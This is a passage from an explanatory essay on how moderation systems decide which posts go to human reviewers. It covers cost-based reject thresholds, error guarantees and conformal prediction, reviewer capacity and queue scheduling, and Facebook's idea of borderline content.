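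*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) shows why moving a single threshold may not correct for inaccurate confidence scores. Suppose a classifier's scores are too high when it labels a post as a violation and too low when it labels a post as harmless. It will block some posts that it should send to reviewers, and send reviewers some posts that it should allow. Raising the threshold reduces these blocks but adds needless reviews, and lowering it does the opposite.

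Their remedy is a separate threshold for each class, which here means a higher one for violations and a lower one for harmless posts. Fumera and Roli had proved that, for any share of rejected items, some set of separate thresholds is at least as accurate as Chow's single one. This is a modest guarantee, since setting all the thresholds to the same value gives Chow's rule. The practical difficulty is finding better values, and their algorithm may miss the best ones. It starts with thresholds so low that the classifier rejects nothing. It then raises them in small steps, each time choosing the change that gains the most accuracy per extra rejection, and stops at the highest rejection rate that the user will accept.

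They tested the method on remote-sensing images of farmland near Feltwell in England, using two classifiers to distinguish sugar beets, potatoes, carrots, stubble and bare soil. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single one at rejection rates of up to 20%. But they chose the thresholds on the same 5,820 pixels they used to measure accuracy. Five adjustable thresholds can fit the quirks of a dataset better than one, so part of the advantage might disappear on new images.

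Safety classifiers do have lopsided errors of this sort. OLMo's calibration gap in Safety-Flag was 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on harmless ones, the reverse of the pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. Temperature scaling cannot correct such an imbalance, because it pulls scores towards 0.5 by the same rule on both sides. Separate thresholds can correct it at least partly. An outsider who knows only that a platform's thresholds are unequal therefore cannot tell whether the reason is that one error is worse than the other or that the classifier is more overconfident about one label.

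Neither remedy helps if the classifier ranks items in the wrong order. When the Safety-Flag benchmark sent the least certain half of the items to review, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, but OLMo still got 24.7% wrong. Many of OLMo's mistakes were among its most confident answers, so a review band covering uncertain scores would not catch them.

### Training with a price for abstaining

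The thresholds so far were set after training. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008), in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, include the cost of abstaining in the training itself. A correct label costs 0, a wrong label costs 1 and an abstention costs d. The classifier produces a number that is positive for one label, negative for the other and close to zero if it should abstain. Ideally, training would find the classifier with the lowest total cost on the labelled examples, but this is often impractical because the cost jumps between 0, d and 1 as an item's output crosses a cut-off.

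Bartlett and Wegkamp replace the jumps with a penalty made of straight lines, which standard methods can minimise efficiently. The penalty rises more steeply when the output is on the wrong side of zero than when it is on the right side but too close to zero. The wrong side is (1 − d)/d times as steep, where d is the loss for abstaining as a fraction of the loss for an error. If d is 0.1, the wrong side is nine times as steep.

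If a post breaks the rule with probability 0.6, moving its output from 0 towards +1, the value for a clear violation, has two effects on the expected penalty. Each unit moved subtracts 0.6, from the chance that the post is a violation, and adds 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, from the chance that it is not. The expected penalty is therefore lowest at an output of zero, and the classifier abstains. At a probability of 0.95, each unit subtracts 0.95 and adds only 0.05 × 9 = 0.45, so the output moves to +1. The two effects balance at a probability of 0.9, which is also the threshold in Chow's rule. Bartlett and Wegkamp prove that the classifier with the lowest expected penalty also has the lowest expected cost.

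A classifier trained this way does not have to distinguish a probability of 0.3 from one of 0.6, since it should abstain in both cases. It only has to place each post on the correct side of d and 1 − d, and it can learn to do so faster if few posts lie near those two values. But the operator must know d before training starts. If reviewers' wages rise, the operator has to retrain the classifier, whereas with calibrated scores it would only have to change two thresholds.

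Bartlett and Wegkamp point out that d can also be read as the highest probability of error that the operator will tolerate on any item the classifier labels. An operator who cannot put a number on the harm of a missed threat may still be able to say how often the system is allowed to be wrong.

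## Second view: the band is set by a guaranteed error rate

An operator might promise that at most 2% of its automatic decisions will be wrong, and send human reviewers any content it cannot decide within that limit. On this view, the middle band is as wide as the promise requires.

According to *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023), the usual reason for setting an error limit is that mistakes and abstentions can have costs in different units. A review costs a few minutes of wages, while a missed threat may lead to an injury. With an error limit, the operator doesn't have to convert one into the other, although choosing 2% over 1% is still a judgement about how much harm to accept.

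### Coverage and selective risk

For a classifier that can abstain, coverage is the share of items it decides itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those items. An operator with an error limit wants the highest coverage that keeps selective risk within the limit. A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. The 10,000 invented posts from the first section give four points on such a curve, if the classifier decides the posts it is most certain about first.

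| Posts that the classifier decides | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of 0.99 | 90% | 90 | 1.00% |
| Certainty of 0.95 or more | 91% | 95 | 1.04% |
| Certainty of 0.70 or more | 97% | 275 | 2.84% |
| All | 100% | 395 | 3.95% |

With an error limit of 4%, the operator needs no middle band. With a limit of 0.5%, the classifier cannot decide anything, because it gets 1% wrong even in its most certain group. With a limit of 2%, it can decide the 9,100 most certain posts and about 311 of the 600 posts with a certainty of 0.70. The other 289 go to reviewers, although they have the same score as those 311.

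Picking at random among those 600 posts is part of the best solution. Franc and colleagues prove that, when the true probabilities are known, an optimal classifier under an error limit decides every item whose risk of error is below some threshold, abstains on every item above it, and may have to choose at random for items exactly at the threshold. The same form is optimal under Chow's rule, which starts from costs, and for an operator who fixes the coverage and minimises the errors, although each approach finds the threshold differently.

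In the example, the average error rate is limited to 2%, but the threshold for a single post is a 30% risk of error, because thousands of easy posts keep the average low. Chow's rule gives the same threshold when a review is counted as 30% as bad as an error. An error limit therefore implies a relative weight for reviews even if nobody chose one, and an outsider who sees only the thresholds cannot tell whether the operator started from that weight or from the error limit.

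The two approaches react differently to a change in traffic. Suppose the number of posts scored 0.01 doubles to 18,000 and everything else stays the same. Chow's thresholds do not change. Under the 2% limit, the extra easy decisions lower the error rate, so the classifier can now decide all 600 posts with a certainty of 0.70 and about 24 of the 300 with a certainty of 0.60. The band shrinks from 589 posts to 276, so an increase in harmless posts, such as holiday photographs, could remove a possible threat from the review queue.

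### How far real classifiers fall short

Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener formalized selective classification in 2010. They split the classifier into two functions, one that picks a label and one that decides whether to give it. They studied the noise-free case, where a perfect rule exists and a classifier that abstains enough can avoid all errors. This case fits comments on which human raters disagree poorly. In 2017, Yonatan Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced a method for trained neural networks. It uses a measure of the network's confidence and a labelled sample to find a threshold that very probably keeps selective risk within a chosen limit.

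A threshold works well only if the classifier is less confident about its mistakes than about its correct answers. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real classifiers with an ideal one that ranks every correct answer above every mistake. If the ideal classifier is right about 90% of items, it can decide 90% of them without any errors. At 95% coverage it must include some mistakes, so its accuracy drops to 90/95, or 94.7%.

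Language models that act as moderators fall well short of this ideal. All the models that *Safety-Flag* ranks are right more than half the time, so if their confidence perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, they would make no errors on the half of items they were most confident about. Qwen2.5-32B still got 4.4% of that half wrong, compared with 13.6% of all items, and OLMo-2-7B did far worse. Abstaining by confidence still beat abstaining at random for every model, by 7.4 to 13.5 percentage points.

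Rabanser and Papernot trace the shortfall to several sources. The model may be too simple for the task, its confidence scores may rank items badly, or the sample may be too small to show its true performance. Some labels also cannot be predicted from the input. If half of all messages reading "See you after school tomorrow" are threats, no ranking based on the text alone can separate the threats from the harmless messages. The ideal curve assumes such cases do not exist, so part of the shortfall is not due to the classifier.

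In tests on images, temperature scaling made the probabilities more accurate but left the gap almost unchanged, because it hardly alters the ranking. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most. The gap grew when the test images differed from the training images, for example because they came from a different hospital.

The ranking problem is severe for hate speech. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found no threshold in any language it examined that caught most hate speech without also flagging a lot of harmless content. Offensive posts that did not attack a protected group made up 38% of the top 0.5% of tweets by hate score. An operator that wants to keep both kinds of error rare will have to leave many such posts undecided.

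The choice of ranking also determines which posts fall in the band. Two classifiers can meet the same 2% error guarantee while sending different posts to reviewers. As Yadav points out, methods that guarantee an error rate set the threshold but don't specify which signal to apply it to.

### Conformal prediction

An operator can also obtain a guarantee without trusting the classifier's probabilities. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, returns a set of labels for each item and guarantees that the set contains the true label at least, say, 90% of the time. This property is called conformal coverage and differs from the share of items that the classifier decides.

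The most common version is split conformal prediction. *SAFER* (2025) and *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) both set out the procedure:

1. Set aside a calibration set of n labelled items that played no part in training the classifier.
2. Give each of these items a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the true label. A high score means that the classifier thought the true label unlikely.
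3. Choose an error allowance α, multiply n + 1 by 1 − α, and round up. If the result is k, the cut-off is the k-th smallest nonconformity score.
4. For a new item, calculate the nonconformity score that each possible label would have, and put every label at or below the cut-off in the prediction set.

With 99 calibration items and an allowance of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If a new item comes from the same source as those 99, its score for its true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the true label is in the set. This holds if the items are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. It holds even with a bad classifier, but many of the sets will then contain every label.

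The size of the calibration set limits how low an error rate an operator can guarantee. With 99 calibration scores, a guaranteed error rate below 1% would require the 100th smallest score, which does not exist. The operator could then keep the guarantee only by putting both labels in every prediction set.

### Two labels or none

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.7. A label then enters the set if its probability is at least 0.3. A post scored 0.45 has a probability of 0.45 for "harmful" and 0.55 for "safe", so its set contains both labels, and the obvious next step is to ask a person. The same happens to every post scored between 0.3 and 0.7, so this range forms a middle band.

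Now suppose the company installs a better model and the 90th smallest score drops to 0.4. A label then needs a probability of at least 0.6 to enter the set. If the post still scores 0.45, neither label qualifies and its set is empty. The same is true of every post scored between 0.4 and 0.6.

An empty set appears because the better model makes fewer errors than the operator allowed, not because the post is neither safe nor harmful. With a cut-off of 0.4, the model gave the true label a probability of at least 0.6 for 90 or more of the 99 calibration posts, so picking the likelier label every time would have produced at most nine errors. The operator can therefore replace each empty set with the likelier label without weakening the guarantee. The first model was not accurate enough for the operator to always use the likelier label. It gave the true label a probability of 0.3 or less for at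 least ten calibration posts, so picking the likelier label would have produced at least ten errors.

The number of labels a post gets depends on the allowance as well as the model. If the operator keeps the better model but lowers the allowance to 5%, the cut-off becomes the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.65, the post scored 0.45 gets both labels again. The post has gone from two labels to none and back to two, although its wording, its score and the rule stayed the same. A two-label set is therefore weak evidence that a post is borderline in the philosophical sense. The joke about murdering a curry could get two labels from a model trained on little British English and one from a model trained on more.

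### What an average can hide

*Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the example of a patient whose prediction set, at 95% confidence, contains diseases B and D. The 95% is how often such sets contain the correct disease over many patients. For a patient with unusual symptoms, the chance that the disease is B or D may be much lower.

Two-label sets raise this average because they always contain the true label. Suppose 600 out of 1,000 posts get both labels and 400 get one label, which is wrong for 100 of them. The sets contain the true label for 900 posts, so a 90% guarantee holds, yet a quarter of the automatic decisions are wrong. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) explains this problem for software that sorts security alerts. The method limits wrong automatic decisions as a share of all alerts, including those on which the software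 abstains. An operator who cares about selective risk needs a method that controls it directly, such as the one for language models in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026).

The errors may also fall mostly on one kind of post. If 5% of posts break the rule, a system that labels everything "safe" is right 95% of the time, so it meets a 90% guarantee while missing every violation. To prevent this, the operator can calibrate on violating posts alone, which limits the share of violations that the system misses. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes an algorithm of this type, which picks a threshold from the held-out scores of one class. Calibrating separately on harmless posts would limit wrongful blocks too.

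Groups of users raise the same problem. An overall error rate of 10% could mean 8% on the nine-tenths of posts written in standard English and 28% on the tenth written in a dialect. Calibrating on each group separately gives each its own guarantee, but requires labelled posts from every group. With n calibration posts, the lowest error rate an operator can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), so 19 labelled posts in a dialect cannot support a limit below 5%. Until it has more, the operator must either pool the dialect with other posts, and give up the separate guarantee, or send more of the dialect posts to human reviewers.

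### The price of a firm promise

The standard conformal guarantee also averages over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With 99 calibration posts, the true conformal coverage of a 90% guarantee could easily be 86% or 94%. A stricter method guarantees, with high probability, that the limit holds for the calibration set the operator has.

In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) measured how much is lost by making this stricter promise. Their system uses a small classifier to predict from a language model's internal activity whether a request is high-stakes. The classifier can escalate a request to a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, whose score then replaces its own. The target was at least 80% accuracy for the whole system, with at most a 10% chance of missing it. The researchers randomly split the data 500 times and compared two ways of choosing the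 threshold. One used a statistical test, and the other accepted any threshold that reached 80% on the same calibration data.

| Result | With the test | Without the test |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that missed the 80% target | 5.6% | 43.6% |
| Trials that found an acceptable threshold | 66.0% | 99.2% |
| Average share of requests escalated | 45.2% | 20.8% |
| Average accuracy | 82.3% | 80.3% |

Choosing a threshold without a test fails so often because one that only just reaches 80% on the calibration data is almost as likely to have a true accuracy below 80% as above it. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) analyses the same mistake and compares it with rules that leave a margin for sampling error. In the experiment by Pona and colleagues, this margin more than doubled the share of escalated requests, with the same classifier, requests and target. Much of the band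 therefore reflected uncertainty about the system's true accuracy, which the researchers had to estimate from about 555 labelled examples. More labels would have narrowed the band. In a third of the trials no threshold passed the test, and an operator in that position could not guarantee the target.

The 80% also counts the larger model's answers, so these figures are not limits on selective risk. Another small classifier predicts how much the larger model would improve on the first answer, and the system escalates the requests with the largest predicted improvement. These requests need not have middling scores. One was a conversation about damaging the tyres of somebody's car, which the first classifier had confidently but wrongly rated as low-stakes.

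*C-SafeGen* (2026) reviews the main safety filters in use, including OpenAI's moderation tools and Meta's LlamaGuard, and finds that they lack formal safety guarantees. The second view is therefore better supported as a proposal for how to set the band than as a description of how companies set it now.

### When live traffic differs from the calibration data

Exchangeability is hard to achieve in moderation. People who want to get past a filter change their wording, so the calibration data go out of date. Platforms also tend to collect human labels for the posts they review, which are harder than average. An operator that calibrated only on those labels would learn little about the posts its classifier decides alone.

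Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) address both problems in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*. They trained a classifier to label prompts for AI assistants as safe or as one of 13 kinds of risk, using only plainly worded prompts. It was 78.5% accurate on new prompts of that kind but 59.1% accurate on prompts reworded to evade safeguards. A cut-off calibrated on the plain prompts would not guarantee an error rate for the reworded ones.

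The method keeps adjusting the cut-off as prompts arrive. For each prompt, it either returns a set of labels or requests the correct label, never both. It requests the correct label for roughly 5% of prompts, picked at random, and uses those labels to estimate how well each possible cut-off would have worked so far. Because the choice is random, the labelled prompts include some that look easy. An operator using it would have to send reviewers some items from outside the middle band.

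In one test on the reworded prompts, with a target setting of 75%, the method returned a set containing the correct label for 72% of prompts, counting those it asked about as failures. The sets held three labels on average. If one of them is "safe", the operator still does not know whether to block the prompt. For the 6,404 prompts and 64 possible cut-offs in this test, the formula guarantees only about 48%, much less than the method achieved. The gap between the guarantee and the target shrinks with the cube root of the number of prompts, so a service with a thousand times as many would have a tenth of the gap, or less than three percentage points. Even then, the guarantee covers only prompts that are fixed in advance, not those from attackers who watch how the system responds and adapt.

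### Labels taken as true

All these methods treat the label recorded in the calibration data as the true label. In moderation, that label is usually the majority vote of a few annotators. Suppose 60% of all potential annotators would call "Someone should slap that minister" a threat. A panel of three would still vote "not a threat" about 35% of the time, and a panel of 15 about 21% of the time. A conformal set containing only "threat" would therefore be counted as correct or incorrect depending on who was on the panel. The guarantee would hold either way, because it is about agreement with the recorded labels.

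Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, argue that majority labels hide this ambiguity. They train one network to predict whether a comment is toxic and how much annotators would disagree about it, then apply conformal prediction to both outputs. Moderators choose how much predicted disagreement should trigger a review. The authors acknowledge that annotators also disagree because of carelessness or missing information, which complicates this approach. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) drops the majority label and uses conformal prediction to compare a model with individual annotators. This can show whose judgements the model follows, but an operator who wants to promise a single error rate must still decide whose labels count as correct.

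## Third view: the band is set by what reviewers can handle

An operator can use a cost rule or an error guarantee to decide which items to send to people, but neither ensures there are enough people to review them. The third view starts from the number of reviewers. The operator ranks items by how much they need review, the reviewers work down the list, and the band ends at the last item they review before time runs out.

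If a platform receives 10 million posts a day and has 50 reviewers who each make 400 decisions, they can check 20,000 posts, or 0.2%. If an election doubles the number of posts, they can check only 0.1%. A post ranked just inside the top 0.2% for review would have reached a reviewer the day before but now does not, even though the post and the rules are the same. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite 60 billion Facebook posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023. At 400 decisions a day each, those reviewers could have checked about 0.3% of posts.

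Capacity limits how many posts the band can hold, but it does not determine which ones. In the invented example from the first section, the band between 0.2 and 0.9 contains 900 posts. If the reviewers have time for only 300, they can prevent 120 errors by checking the 300 posts scored 0.60, or 90 errors by checking half of the 600 posts scored 0.30. If all errors are equally bad, they should check the posts scored 0.60. But if a missed violation does 10 units of harm and a wrongful block does 4, as in the first view, the platform would block both groups if no one reviewed them. Checking a post scored 0.30 then prevents 2.8 units of harm on average, and checking one scored 0.60 prevents only 1.6, so the reviewers should start with the lower scores. The third view therefore needs something like the first view to explain where the band lies.

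### Which posts go first

The best review order also depends on what happens to posts that nobody reviews. Reviewing a post scored 0.85 has a 15% chance of correcting a mistake if the platform would otherwise block it, and an 85% chance if the platform would otherwise leave it up. A platform that leaves unreviewed posts up should therefore begin with the highest-scoring posts that do not trigger automatic removal, rather than the posts its classifier is least sure about.

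Most platforms care about how many people see a violation, so they also consider a post's audience. Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025), in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, describe three methods in use for ordering a review queue. One ranks posts by the probability of a violation alone. Another multiplies that probability by the post's recent views, and the third multiplies it by the post's expected future views.

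Their objection is that an audience is hard to predict at first but easier after a short wait. In their example, one text post and one video arrive in each period, and reviewers can check only one item per period. An unreviewed text post does 2 units of harm in each of five periods, 10 in total. A video does 3 units in its first period. Half the videos then go viral and do 6 units in each of the next four periods, while the other half get no more views. The average video therefore does 15 units of harm in total, so both rules that use audience figures always pick the new video. Half of those reviews go to videos that would have got no more views. It is better to review a text post first, and to review the video one period later only if it has gone viral.

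Gocmen and colleagues, two of whom work at Meta, turned this idea into a ranking formula that caps predicted future views. They tested it on real YouTube viewing histories with invented probabilities of a violation. It prevented as many views of violating content as existing methods did, with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours. If platforms rank posts this way, a post can fall outside the band because few people are watching it, even if its meaning or the rule is unclear.

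A similar issue arises when people check AI systems' answers. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) compares ranking answers by how likely they are to be wrong with a ranking that also considers how serious the error is, how long the review takes and whether a reviewer could do anything about it. Under the second ranking, a moderately doubtful answer about a drug dose might come above an answer that almost certainly gets a film's release date wrong. The benchmark simulates how much a reviewer could help, so it does not show how well real reviewers would do with either ranking.

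### Facebook's queue simulator

Facebook researchers Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021) give an unusually detailed account of such a system in *QUEST*, which describes a simulator the company used to plan its human review. A job is the task of reviewing one piece of content, and two reports of the same post can create two jobs. Similar jobs, such as reviews of suspected hate speech from one region, wait in the same queue. Reviewers can take jobs only from queues that match their skills, including language, so those who speak Portuguese but not Arabic can't help with an Arabic backlog, even when they have spare time.

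Each job's review value is roughly the harm that a review would prevent relative to the effort it takes. The simulator replayed past jobs under a different staffing plan or ranking formula, so managers could see the likely effects before hiring or moving anyone.

In one example, managers consider giving reviewers in Texas an additional queue. This would raise the reviewers' workload from 1,601 to 1,653 hours, out of 1,660 available. Utilisation, the share of available time that they spend on jobs, would rise from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average wait for a decision would rise from 189 to 1,343 seconds. An increase of about 3% in the work makes the wait seven times as long because jobs arrive irregularly and reviewers need spare time to catch up after a rush, and the plan cuts that spare time from 59 hours to 7. The waits come from a simulation and are weak evidence of how fast Facebook was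 in practice, but any queue with irregular arrivals behaves in roughly this way.

The 20,000 daily reviews in the opening example are therefore a ceiling. A platform that sent exactly 20,000 posts a day to its reviewers would soon have a long backlog, and posts would keep collecting views while they waited. To get quick decisions, it has to choose a narrower band and accept that reviewers will sometimes have nothing to do.

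Facebook also used the simulator to choose thresholds. It had people check some of the posts that its classifiers had flagged, depending on the type of content, the number of views and whether the score was below a cutoff. The researchers replayed old data with different cutoffs and compared the number of extra review jobs with the number of mistakes that remained. This is good evidence that capacity influenced the thresholds at one large platform, but it does not show that capacity alone determined them, since the researchers were weighing reviewers' time against errors, much as in Chow's rule.

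### Learning to defer with a queue

Computer scientists use the term "learning to defer" for systems that learn when to leave a decision to a person. Earlier work mostly assigned each review a fixed penalty and assumed that the answer came back at once. Lykouris and Weng add a queue of posts waiting for review. In their model, the software has only a post's type to work with, meaning the features it can extract from the post. It makes a provisional decision to keep or remove the post, decides whether to put it in the queue, and picks the next post whenever a reviewer is free. The reviewer then finds out how harmful the post is and reverses the decision if it was wrong.

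They make two objections to fixed thresholds, which they describe as the usual practice. The first is that a threshold on a post's average expected harm ignores how much posts of the same type differ. The invented types below illustrate this. Harm is measured per period, and a negative number means the post does some good.

| Type | Harm of individual posts | Average harm | Expected loss without review |
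|---|---|---|---|
| A | Half +0.1, half −0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| B | 10% +4, 90% −1 | −0.5 | 0.40 |

Type A is exactly on the border between harmful and harmless, so a band around zero would send it to reviewers. Type B is harmless on average, so the system would publish it without review. But one type B post in ten does serious harm, so reviewing type B prevents eight times as much loss as reviewing type A. This objection depends on harm varying in size. If all violations were equally bad and all harmless posts equally valuable, the average would be enough to rank the posts.

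The other objection is that traffic and staffing change during the day, so fixed thresholds create a backlog in busy hours. In quiet hours, reviewers sit idle while the system makes mistakes on posts just outside the band.

Lykouris and Weng propose comparing the error that a review could avoid with the congestion it would cause, so the same post may go to a reviewer when the queue is short but not when it is long. Their rule multiplies the expected loss in the last column by the number of periods for which people will view the post, then by a small constant. The post joins the queue if the result is at least as large as the number of posts of that type already waiting. With two types and a lifetime of 200 periods, the constant is 1/20. A type B post gets 0.40 × 200 / 20 = 4, so it joins if no more than four other type B posts are waiting. A type A post gets 0.5, so it joins only if no other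 type A posts are waiting.

Lykouris and Weng measure performance by regret, meaning the average extra loss compared with an ideal schedule that has the same reviewers but no queueing delays. In the worst case, a fixed rule's regret grows in proportion to the lifetime of posts, while the new rule's grows with the square root of that lifetime. If posts attracted views for 100 times as long, the bound would be 100 times as high for a fixed rule but only ten times as high for the new one. Lykouris and Weng also prove that no deterministic rule with unchanging instructions can guarantee better than square-root growth.

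Worst cases can be far from ordinary traffic. The worst case for fixed thresholds, for example, includes days when every post is of a type that the thresholds never send to review. The simulations are a little more realistic. In one, reviewing capacity repeatedly dropped from nine units to two, and was at the lower level for a fifth of the time. The new rule came close to the ideal schedule. All five alternatives did much worse, including one that took account of traffic and staffing levels but not the length of the queue. Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues (2026) also report in *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* that simulated moderation recovered better from surges of harmful content when it adjusted to conditions on the platform, although they do not model a shortage of reviewers.

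A full queue can also keep a classifier from improving, because it is trained on reviewers' decisions. Lykouris and Weng give the example of a platform where half the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful, but the classifier has no data on videos yet. Text posts attract views for longer, so they take up all the reviewers' time. The reviewers never see a video, so the classifier gets no evidence that videos are usually harmful and leaves them all up. The remedy is to let one post at a time skip the queue if its label would help the classifier judge posts of that type. Reviewers then spend some of their time on posts they check mainly to improve later decisions.

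Lykouris and Weng assume that a reviewer always sees the true harm, which does not fit cases like the post about slapping a minister. They leave imperfect reviewers as an open problem.

### How a queue changes the price of a review

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, apply the idea to language models that answer questions and can defer to human experts. The system estimates the model's confidence, for example from how many of several attempts gave the same answer. It follows Chow's rule, but the cost of a review includes the delay it causes for later questions. The threshold therefore depends on the length of the queue and the time left in the working period. When the queue is full, the model has to answer every question itself.

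This brings the third view close to the first. Take the earlier costs of 10 for a missed violation and 4 for a wrongful block, and suppose that a review costs 1 in wages and each minute a post waits costs 0.1. Suppose also that reviewers finish one post a minute and no more posts arrive. With an empty queue, a review costs 1.1 in total, and a post scored 0.6 goes to a reviewer. With nine posts already waiting, the same post would take ten minutes, so the total would be 2 and the system would block it without a review. With 18 waiting, the total is 2.9 and the band disappears. An operator who knew the cost of waiting could therefore keep using Chow's rule and update the review cost as the queue changed.

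The system that Saketos and colleagues propose starts without data on how often the model is right at each level of confidence. That data can come only from the experts, since nobody checks the answers the system accepts. It therefore starts with worst-case estimates and sends more questions to the experts, which makes the queue longer. In a test with medical exam questions, taking account of the queue made no difference when experts dealt with each question before the next one arrived, but it made a large difference when they were slower. Saketos and colleagues, too, assume that the experts are always right.

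### Good ranking with poor classification

The best evidence on what a real workforce could cover comes from *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, by Manuel Tonneau and colleagues. They drew samples totalling 540,000 tweets from all the public tweets posted on one day in September 2022, shortly before Twitter changed hands. Three native speakers labelled each tweet under Twitter's own policy. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, or about 225,000 a day in total. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online.

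No threshold worked well for the classifiers, as noted under the second view, but about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. Both findings can hold because hate speech is so rare. Among 100,000 tweets with average figures, 290 are hateful, and about 145 of those are in the top 3,200. If the platform removed all 3,200 automatically, more than 95% of the removals would be wrongful. If reviewers read those tweets first, they would find one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 at random. A classifier that is far too inaccurate to remove posts automatically can therefore still save reviewers most of their work.

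Tonneau and colleagues then simulated what Twitter's moderators could have achieved with such a ranking. They multiplied each tweet's hate score by a measure of its likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes, and assumed that moderators started at the top. They also assumed that three moderators read each tweet and that each moderator read 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, the equivalent of about 267 tweets a day per moderator. The simulation assigned 31% of the moderators to hate speech, matching hate speech's share of manual decisions in a later company report. With the staffing that Twitter reported, the moderators would have prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate speech across the six languages with staffing figures.

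The results differed greatly between languages. The table gives ranking quality as average precision, which is 1 if every hateful tweet ranks above every non-hateful tweet.

| Language | Share of all tweets | Ranking quality | Exposure prevented at reported staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27.6% | 0.11 | Substantial |
| Spanish | 6.7% | 0.28 | Almost none |
| Arabic | 6.6% | 0.08 | Almost none |
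| Portuguese | 5.4% | 0.21 | Almost none |
| French | 1.6% | 0.31 | Substantial |
| German | 0.7% | 0.12 | Substantial |

The ranking was better in Spanish than in English, but Spanish speakers got almost no protection because Twitter had too few Spanish-speaking moderators for the number of tweets. This supports the third view, since neither the classifier nor the wording of the rule can explain the difference. Arabic, however, would have needed at least ten times as many moderators as German for a similar result, partly because it had about nine times as many tweets and partly because the classifier ranked them less well.

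The 24.5% depends on several assumptions. The staffing figures date from October 2023, after large cuts, so Twitter probably had more moderators when people posted these tweets. The simulation also assumes that moderators remove every hateful tweet they read, before it spreads further. And it uses engagement in the first ten minutes both to rank the tweets and to measure the exposure prevented. Real moderators can only prevent later views, which are harder to predict, so the same staff would probably prevent less exposure than the simulation suggests.

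Exposure is also only one measure of harm. Two-thirds of the hateful tweets got no engagement in the first ten minutes, while the top 11% got 80% of the engagement. Prioritizing popular tweets is therefore efficient, but the formula gives a tweet with no early engagement a priority of zero, so an abusive reply that only its target has read would go to the end of the queue.

### The price of more reviewers

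According to Tonneau and colleagues, preventing 80% of exposure in all eight languages would have required 21,665 full-time moderators and cost 7.9% of Twitter's annual revenue. English alone would have cost 1.3% of revenue, and German about $21 million. If one person read each tweet instead of three, the total for all eight languages would fall to 2.6% of revenue. Having three people read each tweet guards against reviewer error, but it means the same workforce can cover only a third as many posts.

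Tonneau and colleagues call their estimates an upper bound, because platforms probably spend less effort on each tweet. But the estimates cover only wages, not management, training or software, so the cost could be higher for a platform that reviewed everything three times.

They compare these costs with the largest fines regulators could impose. Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, and the German law in force at the time allowed up to €50 million. Each maximum is well above the cost of moderating that country's language, so the authors conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms allocate resources rather than technical limits. The evidence for this is fairly strong for English and German, given their assumptions. Technical limits are harder to dismiss for all eight languages together, because much of the cost comes from Arabic and Turkish,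 where the classifiers did worst.

The third view describes any single day well, because a platform cannot review more posts than its staff have time for. Over a year, however, the company decides how many reviewers to employ and which languages they speak. If the band is narrow because too few reviewers speak Spanish, that results from a judgement about whether hiring more Spanish speakers would be worth the wages, even if nobody made that calculation for a single post.

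## Fourth view: borderline content is a category of its own

On the fourth view, a platform would want a middle band even if its classifier were perfect, which is not true on the first three. The band would hold content that the platform allows but does not want to spread. *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* makes the best-known case for this. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, published the note in November 2018, and Facebook (2020) later sent it to Dutch officials working on disinformation.

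### Engagement near the limit

According to Zuckerberg, Facebook's research suggested that the closer content comes to breaking the rules, the more people engage with it, for example by commenting or sharing. On average, this held even when people said afterwards that they did not like the content. Facebook found the pattern in almost every category, including revealing photographs that stop short of nudity and offensive posts that do not meet its definition of hate speech. People who want attention for their posts therefore have a reason to come as close to breaking the rules as they can.

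Zuckerberg accepts that a stricter rule is sometimes worth considering, but argues that the pattern would reappear at the new limit. If Facebook banned jokes about slapping ministers, the most provocative complaint still allowed might be "That minister is a disgrace", and people would compete to write posts like that.

The pattern could have two causes. People may react more to provocative content. If so, a stricter limit leaves the incentive in place but makes the most rewarded posts milder. Or a post may attract attention because it almost breaks a rule, in which case a stricter limit would achieve less. Zuckerberg gives no data that would distinguish the two causes, and he does not explain how Facebook measured closeness to the limit.

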